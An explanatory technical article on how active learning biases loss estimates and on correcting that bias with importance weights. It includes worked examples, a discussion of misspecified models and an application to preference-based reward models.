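# Statistical bias in active learning and its correction by importance weighting

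## What do active learning and loss estimation involve?

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples will be labelled. In ordinary supervised learning, a model learns to predict a label y (such as the topic of a news story) from an input x, using examples that somebody has already labelled correctly. Inputs are often plentiful, but labelling them can be slow and expensive. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that annotating a speech recording word by word can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and annotating its individual sounds can take 400 times as long, so one minute of audio can take a trained linguist nearly seven hours. When only some inputs can be labelled, it makes sense to choose the ones from which the model should learn most.

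Examples chosen for their usefulness are not a random sample, so a model's average loss on them is a biased estimate of its average loss on the population they came from. The standard statistical remedy for unequal sampling is to weight each example by the inverse of its selection probability. Since the mid-2000s, active learning researchers have studied how to apply this remedy and when it is worth using.

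### The active learning loop

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, describe an early version of the procedure, used to sort news stories by topic. A first classifier is trained on a handful of labelled examples and then scores every unlabelled example. A person labels the few examples with the best scores, and a new classifier is trained on everything labelled so far. These steps repeat until the labelling budget runs out. In their experiment, the unlabelled collection held 319,463 newswire headlines. Each run started from three headlines on the topic and requested four more labels per round for 249 rounds, for 999 labels in all. Random sampling would have been a poor way to choose which headlines to label, because the topics were rare. If one text in a thousand is on topic, a random sample of 500 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none.

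The score that ranks the unlabelled examples goes by the name of acquisition function. Lewis and Gale used uncertainty sampling, which for a yes-or-no question picks the examples whose predicted probability of "yes" lies closest to 0.5. A second common choice is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced for models that keep a whole distribution of plausible parameter settings θ in place of a single best one. BALD picks the example on which those settings disagree most, as measured by

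$$H[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big],$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and D is the data labelled so far. The first term is the uncertainty of the overall prediction; the second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one knew θ.

Uncertainty sampling and BALD can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for each of two inputs, A and B. For A, every plausible parameter setting gives 0.5, as it would for a fair coin. For B, half the settings give 0.99 and the other half give 0.01. Uncertainty sampling ranks A and B equally. BALD gives A a score of zero, since a label for A would not help distinguish between the settings, and gives B a score of about 0.64 out of a maximum of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

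Settles describes the usual practice as adding each newly labelled example to the labelled set and then training as in any supervised problem. Training therefore uses no information about how the example was selected.

Unlabelled examples can reach the learner in two main ways. In the stream setting, they arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to request each label. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) uses this setting. At step t, the algorithm receives x_t, computes a probability p_t from x_t and the history so far, and requests the label y_t with probability p_t. In the pool setting, the learner has a fixed set of N unlabelled examples from the start, compares them all, and picks M of them for labelling, usually with M much smaller than N. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using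 Representation Analysis* (2025) counts pool-based sampling among the most widely adopted strategies. In a third arrangement, the learner generates its own inputs, but this can work poorly with human labellers. Settles describes an attempt at handwriting recognition in which many of the generated images contained no recognisable character.

The selection probability is the known probability that the learner picks an example for labelling at a given step. In a stream, it is the probability p_t of picking the current example. In a pool, the selection probabilities form a distribution over all the unlabelled examples, so they sum to one at each step. If the learner picked uniformly for its m-th label, each remaining example would have probability 1/(N − m + 1). A rule that always picks the top-scoring example has degenerate selection probabilities, one for that example and zero for the rest.

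### Loss, risk and estimators

A loss function ℓ turns a prediction and the true label into a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. The 0–1 loss charges 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The squared loss charges the square of the error, and the logistic loss charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. Write f_θ for a model with parameters θ. Its population risk is its expected loss on the distribution p one cares about:

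$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big].$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because it averages over all the examples that could ever turn up. The pool risk replaces that expectation with an average over the N examples in the pool:

$$R_{\text{pool}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(y_n, f_\theta(x_n)).$$

Computing the average loss over all N examples requires all N labels, and active learning is meant to avoid collecting them all. With only M labels, we have to estimate that average. The obvious estimate is the unweighted average loss over the M labelled examples, called the naive estimate.

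An estimator is any rule that turns the available data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Since the data are partly a matter of chance, so is the guess, and statisticians describe its quality by imagining many repetitions of the whole procedure. Bias is the average of the guesses minus the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. The two add up to the mean squared error:

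$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) use the definition in which the estimator's mean squared error goes to zero as the number of labels goes to infinity.

An unbiased estimator can be inaccurate, and collecting more data does not always improve it. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of the population. Its average 0–1 loss over 100 randomly drawn examples is an unbiased estimate of that error rate, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3 percentage points. With 10,000 examples the standard deviation is 0.3 points, and it keeps falling towards zero as the sample grows, so the estimator is consistent. An estimator that uses only the first example's loss is also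 unbiased, but its standard deviation stays at 30 points however many labels are collected. An estimator that always returns 12 per cent has no variance but a constant bias of 2 points.

"Bias" also has another meaning in machine learning. When Settles splits a learner's expected error into noise, bias and variance, bias is the error that comes from the model class, such as the error of a straight line fitted to a curve. Here, "bias" means the bias of an estimator unless stated otherwise.

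Ordinary training minimises an average loss over the labelled examples because that average stands in for the population risk, the quantity one would minimise if one could. The justification takes one line. For n examples and a fixed θ, with ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on the i-th example,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)\Big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\ell_i(\theta)] = R(\theta).$$

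The first equality always holds. The second requires every example to follow the population distribution. Random drawing ensures this, but deliberate choice generally does not. If the draws are also independent, the variance of the average is the variance of a single loss divided by n, so the average varies less as n grows. When the pool is a random sample from the population, the pool risk is also an average of this kind, and for a large pool it will usually be close to the population risk.

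That line also requires θ to be fixed independently of the examples, and training always breaks this condition. Training picks parameters that make the loss on the training examples small, so the training loss tends to be lower than the loss on new data, even when the examples are a random sample. Farquhar and colleagues call this gap overfitting bias and distinguish it from the bias that non-uniform selection causes. The usual precaution is to measure the finished model's loss on examples held out from training.

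### Comparisons and reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for adapting language models to what people want, the usual label is a preference between two responses to the same prompt, rather than a class or a number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores each response. Last, they optimise the language model to produce responses that score well. The method relies on comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

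Scores come out of comparisons by way of an assumption that dates from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, whose early uses included the ranking of sports teams. It takes the chance of preferring response a to response b, given prompt x, to be

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one story that leads to this formula. Every response has a definite underlying value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal deviation, and the difference between an annotator's deviations for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. The annotator then simply picks the response that looks better.

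Training uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed preference:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two responses equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 units higher, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected one 2 units higher. This is the logistic loss again. When the reward is a linear function of features of the prompt and response, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), the difference in rewards is η·(φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)), so fitting η is logistic regression on the feature differences. In practice, a neural network usually computes the features and is trained together with η, but the loss has the same form. An "example" is now a prompt with two responses, its label records which response was chosen, and the definitions of risk, bias and variance stay the same.

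The set-up has two features that ordinary classification lacks. First, the loss depends only on differences in reward, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. Second, the comparisons are very sparse. Each team in a sports league plays many times, but Sun and colleagues note that a typical preference dataset compares each response just once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. A reward model can score responses it has never seen only because it generalises through features that responses share.

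Human comparisons are expensive and take time to collect, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) stresses. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) add in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the expense is greatest in expert domains and in languages or subjects with little existing data. They draw responses from 30 language models for each prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs, and ask for a judgement on only one. Their procedure applies the active learning loop to preference data. For each batch of prompts, they generate the candidate responses, predict a reward for each with an upper and a lower bound, select one pair per prompt, obtain a preference, and retrain the reward model on all the preferences collected so far. In their experiments, the preferences come from a large language model standing in for human annotators.

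Acquisition functions carry over as well. Houlsby and colleagues extended BALD to pairwise preferences in their original paper. For the linear reward model, Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of a comparison, a measure of how much its outcome should narrow down η, as

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\varphi\,\Delta\varphi^{\top},$$

with p the predicted chance that the first response wins and Δφ the difference in features. The factor p(1 − p) is greatest at a predicted tie, and a large Δφ means that the two responses differ a good deal in ways the model can register. Researchers do not agree on what makes a pair worth asking about, however. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* favours near-ties in reward, while two of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose look for pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

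### What the labels are for

A company that wants to know the error rate of a finished spam filter has to estimate the risk R(θ) of a model whose parameters θ are fixed. This risk is a single number, and a good estimator of it has a small mean squared error.

Fitting a model's parameters can use the same average of losses, but the result depends only on where that average reaches its minimum, not on how high it is. Adding 0.05 to the estimated loss of every candidate model would make the reported loss for the spam filter wrong without changing which candidate is chosen, whereas a smaller error that favoured some candidates over others could change the choice. For fitting, consistency means that a learner with an unlimited supply of labels converges to the best predictor in its class, and Beygelzimer and colleagues ask whether this happens.

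A reward model faces a further demand because someone will optimise against it. Liu and colleagues distinguish the learned reward from the true utility it approximates, and observe that optimisation can steer a language model towards responses that were rare or missing in the comparison data. The utility of those responses then matters, and a low average loss on the original comparisons does not establish it. Defining the "risk" of a reward model therefore requires a target distribution, which specifies the prompts and responses on which its errors count. For a spam filter, the natural target is the mail that people receive, but for a reward model it may be the output of a language model that does not yet exist when the annotators make their comparisons.

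## Why is the average loss on chosen labels biased?

In the spam filter example, training is finished, so θ is fixed, and the pool contains only messages that were not used in training. Each message n in the pool therefore has a definite loss ℓ_n, which is unknown until someone labels the message. If an acquisition function chooses which messages to label, the naive estimate will usually be biased, and the bias comes entirely from how the messages were chosen.

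### The expected naive estimate

Let q₁(n) be the probability of picking message n first. The expected loss on the first label is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{i_1}] = \sum_{n=1}^{N} q_1(n)\,\ell_n,$$

whereas the pool risk is the same sum with 1/N in place of q₁(n). For later labels the probabilities change, because the learner has removed some messages from the pool and may have learned from their labels. Farquhar and colleagues write μ_m for the expected loss of the m-th pick. The expected naive estimate is then the average of μ₁ to μ_M, which in general differs from the true risk.

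A second way of writing the same quantity makes the cause easier to see. Let π_n be the probability that message n is among the M labelled messages by the end, at whatever step the learner picks it. These probabilities sum to M, so under uniform picking each equals M/N. For a given pool,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{naive estimate}] - R_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\pi_n - \frac{M}{N}\Big)\ell_n = \frac{N}{M}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\pi,\ell),$$

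where Cov is the covariance across the pool between an item's chance of being labelled and its loss. This difference is the active learning bias. It is positive if high-loss items are more likely to get labels and negative if they are less likely. If the pool is itself a random sample, its risk equals the population risk on average, so averaging the difference over possible pools gives the bias relative to the population.

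Uneven selection alone therefore does not cause bias. If a company labelled messages in alphabetical order of sender, its selection would be very uneven, but its estimate would be off only to the extent that the filter's performance depended on the sender's place in the alphabet.

### A pool of four

Take a pool of four items with losses 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, so that the pool risk is 0.5. The learner picks without replacement, with chances proportional to 1, 1, 1 and 3. The first pick is the hardest item half the time and each of the others one time in six, so its expected loss is

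$$\tfrac{1}{6}(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.2) = 0.733.$$

For the second pick there are two cases. If the hardest item has already gone, the remaining three are equally likely and their mean loss is 0.267. If it is still there, its chance is now three in five, and the expected loss is 0.84 or 0.80, depending on which item went first. Weighting these cases by their probabilities gives 0.547, and the average over two labels is 0.64. The remaining steps work the same way:

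| Labels so far | Expected loss of the latest pick | Expected naive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.500 |

The covariance formula gives the same answer. After two labels, the hardest item has an 80 per cent chance of being in the sample, and each of the others has a 40 per cent chance. Uniform picking would give every item a 50 per cent chance.

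The bias fades as labels accumulate because each item can enter the average only once. The learner tends to pick the hardest item early, so later picks are easier and lower the average. Once every item has a label, every π_n equals one and the order of picking no longer affects the average.

Active learning aims to stop long before the whole pool is labelled, so the bias remains in practice. In a very large pool with the same mix of losses and the same relative chances, the naive estimate would average about 0.72 with a tenth of the pool labelled and about 0.63 with half labelled. If the fraction labelled stayed the same, a larger number of labels would reduce the variance around these averages but would not move them to 0.5.

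### Which way the bias goes

Acquisition functions usually favour examples that the model predicts badly, so the naive estimate usually overstates the risk. Uncertainty sampling, for example, picks the inputs whose predictions are least certain. If a classifier's predicted probabilities match how often it is right, a prediction of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, which is the highest possible. The least certain inputs are then the ones with the highest expected 0–1 loss. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) add in *Active Testing* that the overstatement should be larger for overconfident models. A comparison between two models could therefore be wrong even if the same method picked the labels for both.

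The bias changes sign when selection favours examples with low losses. If one of the items with loss 0.2 in the four-item pool had the triple chance of selection instead, the naive estimate would average 0.40 after one label and 0.44 after two, both below the true value of 0.5.

The average loss on chosen labels can be biased when a model is confidently wrong. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) considers the search for rare documents, where the first labelled set may contain only some kinds of the wanted documents. The first classifier may give the other kinds low scores, and a strategy that relies on those scores may never select them. The average would then leave out the classifier's worst misses.

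The direction of the bias also depends on the loss function. Under the logistic loss, a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 whichever label is correct. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 if right and 4.6 if wrong. If 20 per cent of the predictions at 0.99 are wrong, their average loss is about 0.93, which is higher than that of the uncertain predictions. The average logistic loss on labels chosen by uncertainty sampling would then be too low, while the error rate on them would still be too high, since the uncertain predictions are wrong half the time. Severe enough overconfidence can therefore turn the overstatement of the loss into an understatement, rather than enlarging it as Kossen and colleagues expect.

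### Measurements on fixed models

Farquhar and colleagues tested the prediction by holding a model fixed and comparing the naive estimate with the model's true risk. Their simplest case used a linear function, the squared loss and a pool of 101 points, with five in a small cluster near x = −1 and the rest in two larger clusters between 0 and 1.5. The true relation between x and y was curved, so no straight line could match it. The selection rule used only distances between inputs, giving higher probability to points far from those already picked. Over 1,000 acquisition runs, with budgets from 10 to 100 labels, the naive estimate was biased upwards until the pool ran out. A rule that favours unusual inputs can therefore produce the bias without estimating the loss, if the model does worse on those inputs.

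The other two cases used a Bayesian convolutional neural network, an image classifier with a probability distribution over its roughly 80,000 parameters. One dataset was a deliberately messy version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers gave random labels to a tenth of the training images and removed images of some digits until there were 100 images of zero for every image of nine. They trained one network on 1,000 images, froze it, and picked test images with a randomised form of BALD. The naive estimate again overstated the risk. On FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the bias was small and all the estimates varied widely from run to run.

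These results are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. The paper shows the sizes only in plots, and it does not state how many acquisition runs produced the two network results. The MNIST result also comes from a single trained network, and another network could have a different pattern of errors.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) replicated this finding with a different kind of model in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. They used networks that treat depth as uncertain, and ran 40 repetitions on each of nine regression datasets. The naive estimate tended to be higher than the risk, and the gap approached zero only as the number of labels approached the size of the pool. (Both groups subtract the estimate from the risk, so they report an overestimate as a negative bias.) In both studies, weighted versions of the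 average removed the bias.

### Overfitting and label noise

The analysis so far assumes a fixed model. If the same labels also train the model, they introduce overfitting bias, which usually has the opposite sign to active learning bias because overfitting makes the training loss too low. Farquhar and colleagues separate the two by first reweighting the training loss to correct for uneven selection, then counting any remaining gap between the reweighted loss and the loss on new data as overfitting bias. Uniform sampling prevents active learning bias but not overfitting bias. How the two interact during training is a separate question.

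Label noise is different again. Some inputs have no single right answer, and two careful annotators may label the same message differently. In the usual set-up, active learning does not distort this randomness. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) states the condition formally: each pick may depend on the inputs, the earlier picks and the earlier labels, but on nothing revealed later. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) likewise lets the learner choose the input while the label still comes from the ordinary distribution of labels for that input. So if labels for different inputs are independent, the example obtained at step m follows

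$$q_m(x)\,p(y \mid x) \quad\text{instead of}\quad p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

Only the first factor changes. An item's own label cannot affect whether the learner picks it, because nobody has seen that label yet.

The bias depends on each input's expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the labels the input might receive. Inputs with inherently noisy labels have a high expected loss. If the acquisition function favours them, the naive estimate is too high because it includes too many of these inputs, even though their labels are a fair sample of what annotators would say about them.

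The condition can fail. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a variant in which all the labels already exist and the aim is to reduce the compute used to run a large model. Selection may then depend on the labels too, in which case the chosen examples no longer have the usual mix of labels for their inputs. Annotators could cause a similar problem by skipping ambiguous cases, if cases with one true label are more often ambiguous than cases with another.

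Wrong labels are a further problem because they change the losses. If a tenth of the recorded labels are wrong, even the average loss over the whole pool is calculated partly from wrong labels, and no selection method can fix that. Wrong labels can also make an active estimate less accurate. In one test on sentences labelled by sentiment, Berrada and colleagues traced the poor performance of their weighted estimate to a large number of incorrect labels. A plausible explanation is that the model guiding the selection predicted low losses for mislabelled sentences, so the method rarely selected some of the items with the highest losses.

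### How often researchers have dealt with it

Farquhar (2022) recounts in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that David MacKay noted the bias in 1992 but dismissed it. MacKay argued that, given a statistical model, the likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to the observed data) contains all the evidence, however one chose the data. That argument concerns what one should infer about a model's parameters, and it does not make the naive estimate an accurate measure of a fixed model's risk.

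In a survey they call informal, Farquhar and colleagues checked how researchers handled the bias in practice. They looked at the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that applied active learning to image data with neural networks and cited a 2017 paper on active learning for images. Two of the 15 mentioned the bias, and none corrected it. In at least two papers, the researchers gave a different reason for using active learning. They expected their pool to be unrepresentative already and hoped that active selection would compensate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this works only if the chosen examples happen to resemble the population more closely than the pool does. Fifteen highly cited papers from one line of work cannot show how often researchers across the field mention or correct the bias.

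A much larger review in another field suggests that the neglect has continued. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, examined 164 studies, mostly of sound recordings and camera-trap images of animals. They warn that error rates estimated from uncertainty-sampled labels are systematically too high, and they describe this bias as the intended behaviour of the selection mechanism. They report that the literature rarely acknowledges the conflict between choosing labels for training and using them for validation. Most studies take their validation data from ready-made benchmarks and almost never count the work of labelling it. Without a benchmark, a monitoring programme's own experts would have to supply those labels.

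## When does the bias change what a model learns?

A wrong estimate of the loss does not always lead to wrong parameters, because uneven selection can raise the average loss without moving its minimum. Whether the minimum moves depends mostly on the model class. A model is misspecified if nothing in its class describes exactly how labels arise, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. For misspecified models, the choice of examples can change the fitted parameters even with unlimited labels.

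### Fitting a slope to two inputs

Suppose that the only inputs are x = 1 and x = 2, that they are equally common in the population, and that the label is always y = x². A learner fits the model y = θx by minimising the squared loss. No slope fits both inputs, since x = 1 calls for θ = 1 and x = 2 calls for θ = 2. If a share s of the labelled examples has x = 2, the average loss is

$$(1-s)(1-\theta)^2 + s(4-2\theta)^2, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \theta = \frac{1+7s}{1+3s}.$$

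The fitted slope is therefore a compromise that depends on s:

| Share of labels at x = 2 | Slope fitted to y = x² | Population risk of that slope | Slope fitted to y = 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.308 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.973 | 0.47 | 1.5 |

The best slope for this population is 1.8. A learner that picks x = 2 nine times in ten gets 1.973 instead, which is almost exact at x = 2 but fits worse than 1.8 at x = 1. The naive estimate of the loss also ranks the two slopes in the wrong order, giving 0.10 for 1.973 and 0.21 for 1.8. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not correct the error.

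Importance weights correct this bias. Each input's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the labels, which gives 0.5/0.1 = 5 for x = 1 and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for x = 2. With these weights, each input again counts for half of the average, and the fitted slope returns to 1.8.

If the truth were y = 1.5x, the slope 1.5 would have zero loss at both inputs, so every mix of the inputs would give 1.5. Zero-mean noise in the labels would not change the best slope. For example, if labels at x = 2 had noise with mean zero and variance 1, and labels at x = 1 had none, the slope 1.5 would have a population risk of 0.5. Picking x = 2 nine times in ten would give a naive estimate of 0.9 on average, which is far too high, but the slope 1.5 would still have the lowest expected estimate.

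### Shimodaira's dividing line

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, established a general result on how to weight training examples under covariate shift, where the training inputs follow a different distribution from the target inputs but the distribution of labels for any given input is the same. Active learning produces this situation whenever selection depends only on inputs and past labels. Shimodaira judged a fitted model by how far its predicted label probabilities are from the true ones, on average over the target distribution. With enough data, the best weight for a misspecified model is the ratio of an input's density in the population to its density in the sample, whereas for a correct model it is best to weight every example equally.

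A short argument, which Tian (2024) sets out in *Lecture 3*, explains why a correct model needs no weights. Let θ* be the true parameters and let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label. At any single input x, the expected loss of some other θ exceeds that of θ* by

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \ge 0,$$

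where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. Since θ* has the lowest expected loss at every input separately, it also has the lowest expected loss under every mix of inputs. A misspecified model has no such θ*. Improving its fit at some inputs makes it worse at others, and the mix decides which inputs win.

The same inequality holds at each step of active learning, as long as selection does not depend on the label itself. The chosen inputs must also vary enough to determine the parameters. A thousand labels at x = 2 cannot determine both the slope and the intercept of a line, even if the true function is a line.

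How much of the model has to be correct depends on the loss. Bach (2006) notes in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* that for least squares, the model must only give the right average label at each input, so the noise need not follow a normal distribution. For logistic regression, the model must give the right probability of each label. Few models in practice meet either condition exactly, and the Bradley–Terry model of preferences can also fail to do so.

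### What unnecessary weights cost

When the truth is y = 1.5x, the weighted fit also converges to 1.5, but usually more slowly. Suppose the labels at both inputs have noise of variance σ², and nine-tenths of n labels are at x = 2. The variance of the fitted slope is 0.27σ²/n without weights and 0.58σ²/n with them. A random sample, with half its labels at each input, would give 0.40σ²/n, so active learning with weights does worse here than random sampling.

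The weighted least-squares fit is less precise here because the weights shift emphasis from the labels at x = 2 to the few at x = 1. A change in slope moves the prediction twice as far at x = 2 as at x = 1. If the noise is equal at both points, labels at x = 2 therefore give a more precise estimate of the slope, and the learner was right to favour them. If all the noise were at x = 2, the weights would happen to favour the noise-free labels, and the weighted fit would be more precise.

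Shimodaira proved that the unweighted fit is best among weighted likelihood methods when the model is correct and the sample is large. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to all possible methods. Under some regularity conditions, they showed that the unweighted fit has an expected excess risk (its risk minus that of the best parameters) of roughly

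$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_T I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

and that no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. I_S is the Fisher information that an average selected example carries about the parameters, and I_T is the same quantity for the target distribution. With a single slope and equal noise, the trace is just the average of x² in the target divided by its average in the sample. It equals 1 for a random sample, 0.68 if the learner picks x = 2 nine times in ten, and 1.92 if it picks x = 1 nine times in ten. Selection therefore still affects how quickly a correct model learns, although it does not affect where the fit ends up.

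Their proof assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it does not directly cover a learner whose choices depend on past labels. They argue that the result is relevant to modern practice because large models are expressive enough to be approximately correct. For misspecified models, they prove that the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong parameters in cases where the weighted fit converges to the right ones. Their guarantee for the weighted fit requires a limit on the size of the weights, which the unweighted fit does not need.

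With a limited number of labels, a misspecified model may still do better without weights. In the y = x² example with noisy labels, the unweighted slope is off by 0.173 on average, however many labels there are, but it varies less than the weighted slope. The squared bias equals the difference in variance at about 10σ² labels, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The weighted slope therefore becomes more accurate on average after about ten labels if σ is 1, but only after more than 90 if σ is 3. For moderate samples, Shimodaira therefore recommended weights between uniform and full, chosen by minimising an estimate of the expected loss.

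### The likelihood principle

The case of a correct model also explains why MacKay could dismiss the bias by appealing to the likelihood alone, a position known as the likelihood principle. For actively chosen data, the probability of everything the learner has seen is

$$\prod_{m=1}^{M} q_m(x_m \mid \text{past}) \;\times\; \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(y_m \mid x_m, \theta).$$

The selection probabilities q_m do not depend on θ. They multiply the likelihood of every candidate value of θ by the same number, so they cancel in a Bayesian update. Two learners that arrived at the same labelled examples by different selection rules should therefore draw the same conclusions about θ.

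Farquhar and colleagues reply that the likelihood principle is itself controversial and that the argument assumes the model is correct. That assumption fails in the two-input example, where y = x². A Bayesian who assumes y = θx plus normal noise, and who labels x = 2 nine times in ten, will become steadily more certain that θ is close to 1.973. The calculation is valid given the assumption, but no true θ exists. The slope that predicts best depends on how common the two inputs are in the population, which the likelihood does not include.

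MacKay's defenders could say that the model is at fault and that the Bayesian should improve it. Adding an x² term would make the fit exact under any mix that includes both inputs. Improving the model is better than weighting if one can work out what is missing from it. Weighting is useful when nobody knows what is missing, or when there is a reason to keep the simple model.

### Learners that never find the best classifier

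Before researchers studied the bias of loss estimates, they worried about active learners that fail however many labels they get. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which all the data lie along a line, in four separate groups:

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | negative |
| Small positive group | 5% | positive |
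| Centre | 5% | negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
| Far right | 45% | positive |

The learner chooses a threshold and labels everything to its right positive. No threshold classifies every point correctly, so the model is misspecified. The best threshold lies just to the left of the small positive group and misclassifies only the negative half of the centre group, for an error of 2.5 per cent.

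Suppose that an active learner starts with a few random labels and then uses uncertainty sampling, which here means requesting the label of the point closest to the current threshold. Most of the first labels will come from the two large groups. Ten random labels, for instance, miss the small positive group 60 per cent of the time. The first threshold then falls between the large groups, inside the centre group, and every point whose label the learner requests is in the centre group too. The threshold settles where the labels in that group change from negative to positive, and the learner still predicts with confidence that everything further left is negative. Its error is 5 per cent, twice the best possible, and further labels will not reduce it. Random sampling would eventually have found the better threshold. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse with many input dimensions, because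 there are more regions where a group can be overlooked.

This learner needs both random picks and weights. Once it has settled in the centre group, the small positive group has a selection probability of zero, so it has no labels to weight. Occasional random picks would supply some, but too few to correct the bias without weighting. Suppose that the learner picks at random from all the data one time in ten and otherwise picks evenly from the centre group. Only 0.5 per cent of its labels would come from the small positive group, while about 45 per cent would come from the negative half of the centre group. On the unweighted labels, the worse threshold would have an error of 0.5 per cent and the better one an error of about 45 per cent. Weighting would restore the true figures of 5 and 2.5 per cent.

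Other methods address the bias without importance weights. Dasgupta and Hsu's method divides the data into clusters and picks points at random within each cluster, which keeps the estimated mix of labels in each cluster reliable. Dasgupta's survey, *Two faces of active learning*, describes another method, which keeps every classifier that the labels have not yet ruled out and requests a point's label whenever these classifiers disagree about it. In the four-group example, these classifiers would include every threshold between the two large groups, so the learner would request labels from the small positive group.

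When the remaining classifiers all agree on a point, the method uses their shared answer as the point's label. If that answer is wrong, the mistake changes the measured error of every remaining classifier by the same amount, so their ranking stays correct. Beygelzimer and colleagues objected in 2008 that such methods had yet to see practical use. The methods were designed for the 0–1 loss and were hard to adapt to other losses, and they typically required listing all the candidate classifiers, which usually takes far too long to compute.

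### Early weighted methods

Importance weights can be used with many more loss functions, and by 2006 several researchers had built active learning methods around them. Sugiyama (2006), in *Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression*, considered linear models that are nearly correct. He wrote the true function as

$$f(x) = g(x) + \delta\, r(x),$$

where g is the best fit that the model class allows on the target distribution, r is the shape of the remaining error, scaled to a standard size, and δ is its magnitude. With n labels, the variance of the fitted function is of order 1/n with or without weights. The squared bias is of order δ²/n with weights, but it stays at order δ² without them. A hundred times as many labels would therefore cut the squared bias of the weighted fit by a factor of about a hundred and would leave that of the unweighted fit unchanged. This puts a limit on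 the argument that approximately correct models need no correction. A small error in the model is harmless only while δ² is small compared with 1/n, and n grows as labelling continues.

Sugiyama's method chooses all the inputs before anyone labels them. It draws a set of inputs from each candidate input distribution and calculates, without labels, the variance that a weighted fit to each set would have. It then requests labels for the set with the smallest predicted variance and fits the model with weights.

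Sugiyama's method ignores the remaining bias, which is safe only if the model is nearly correct, and it requires a known target density or a good estimate of one. Sugiyama credits Wiens with an earlier method of the same general type, and Kanamori and Shimodaira with a two-stage method that also works when the model is badly wrong. The two-stage method must first use some of its labels on a random sample. Sugiyama doubts that its wider guarantee has much practical value, since even the best fit of a badly wrong model may predict poorly.

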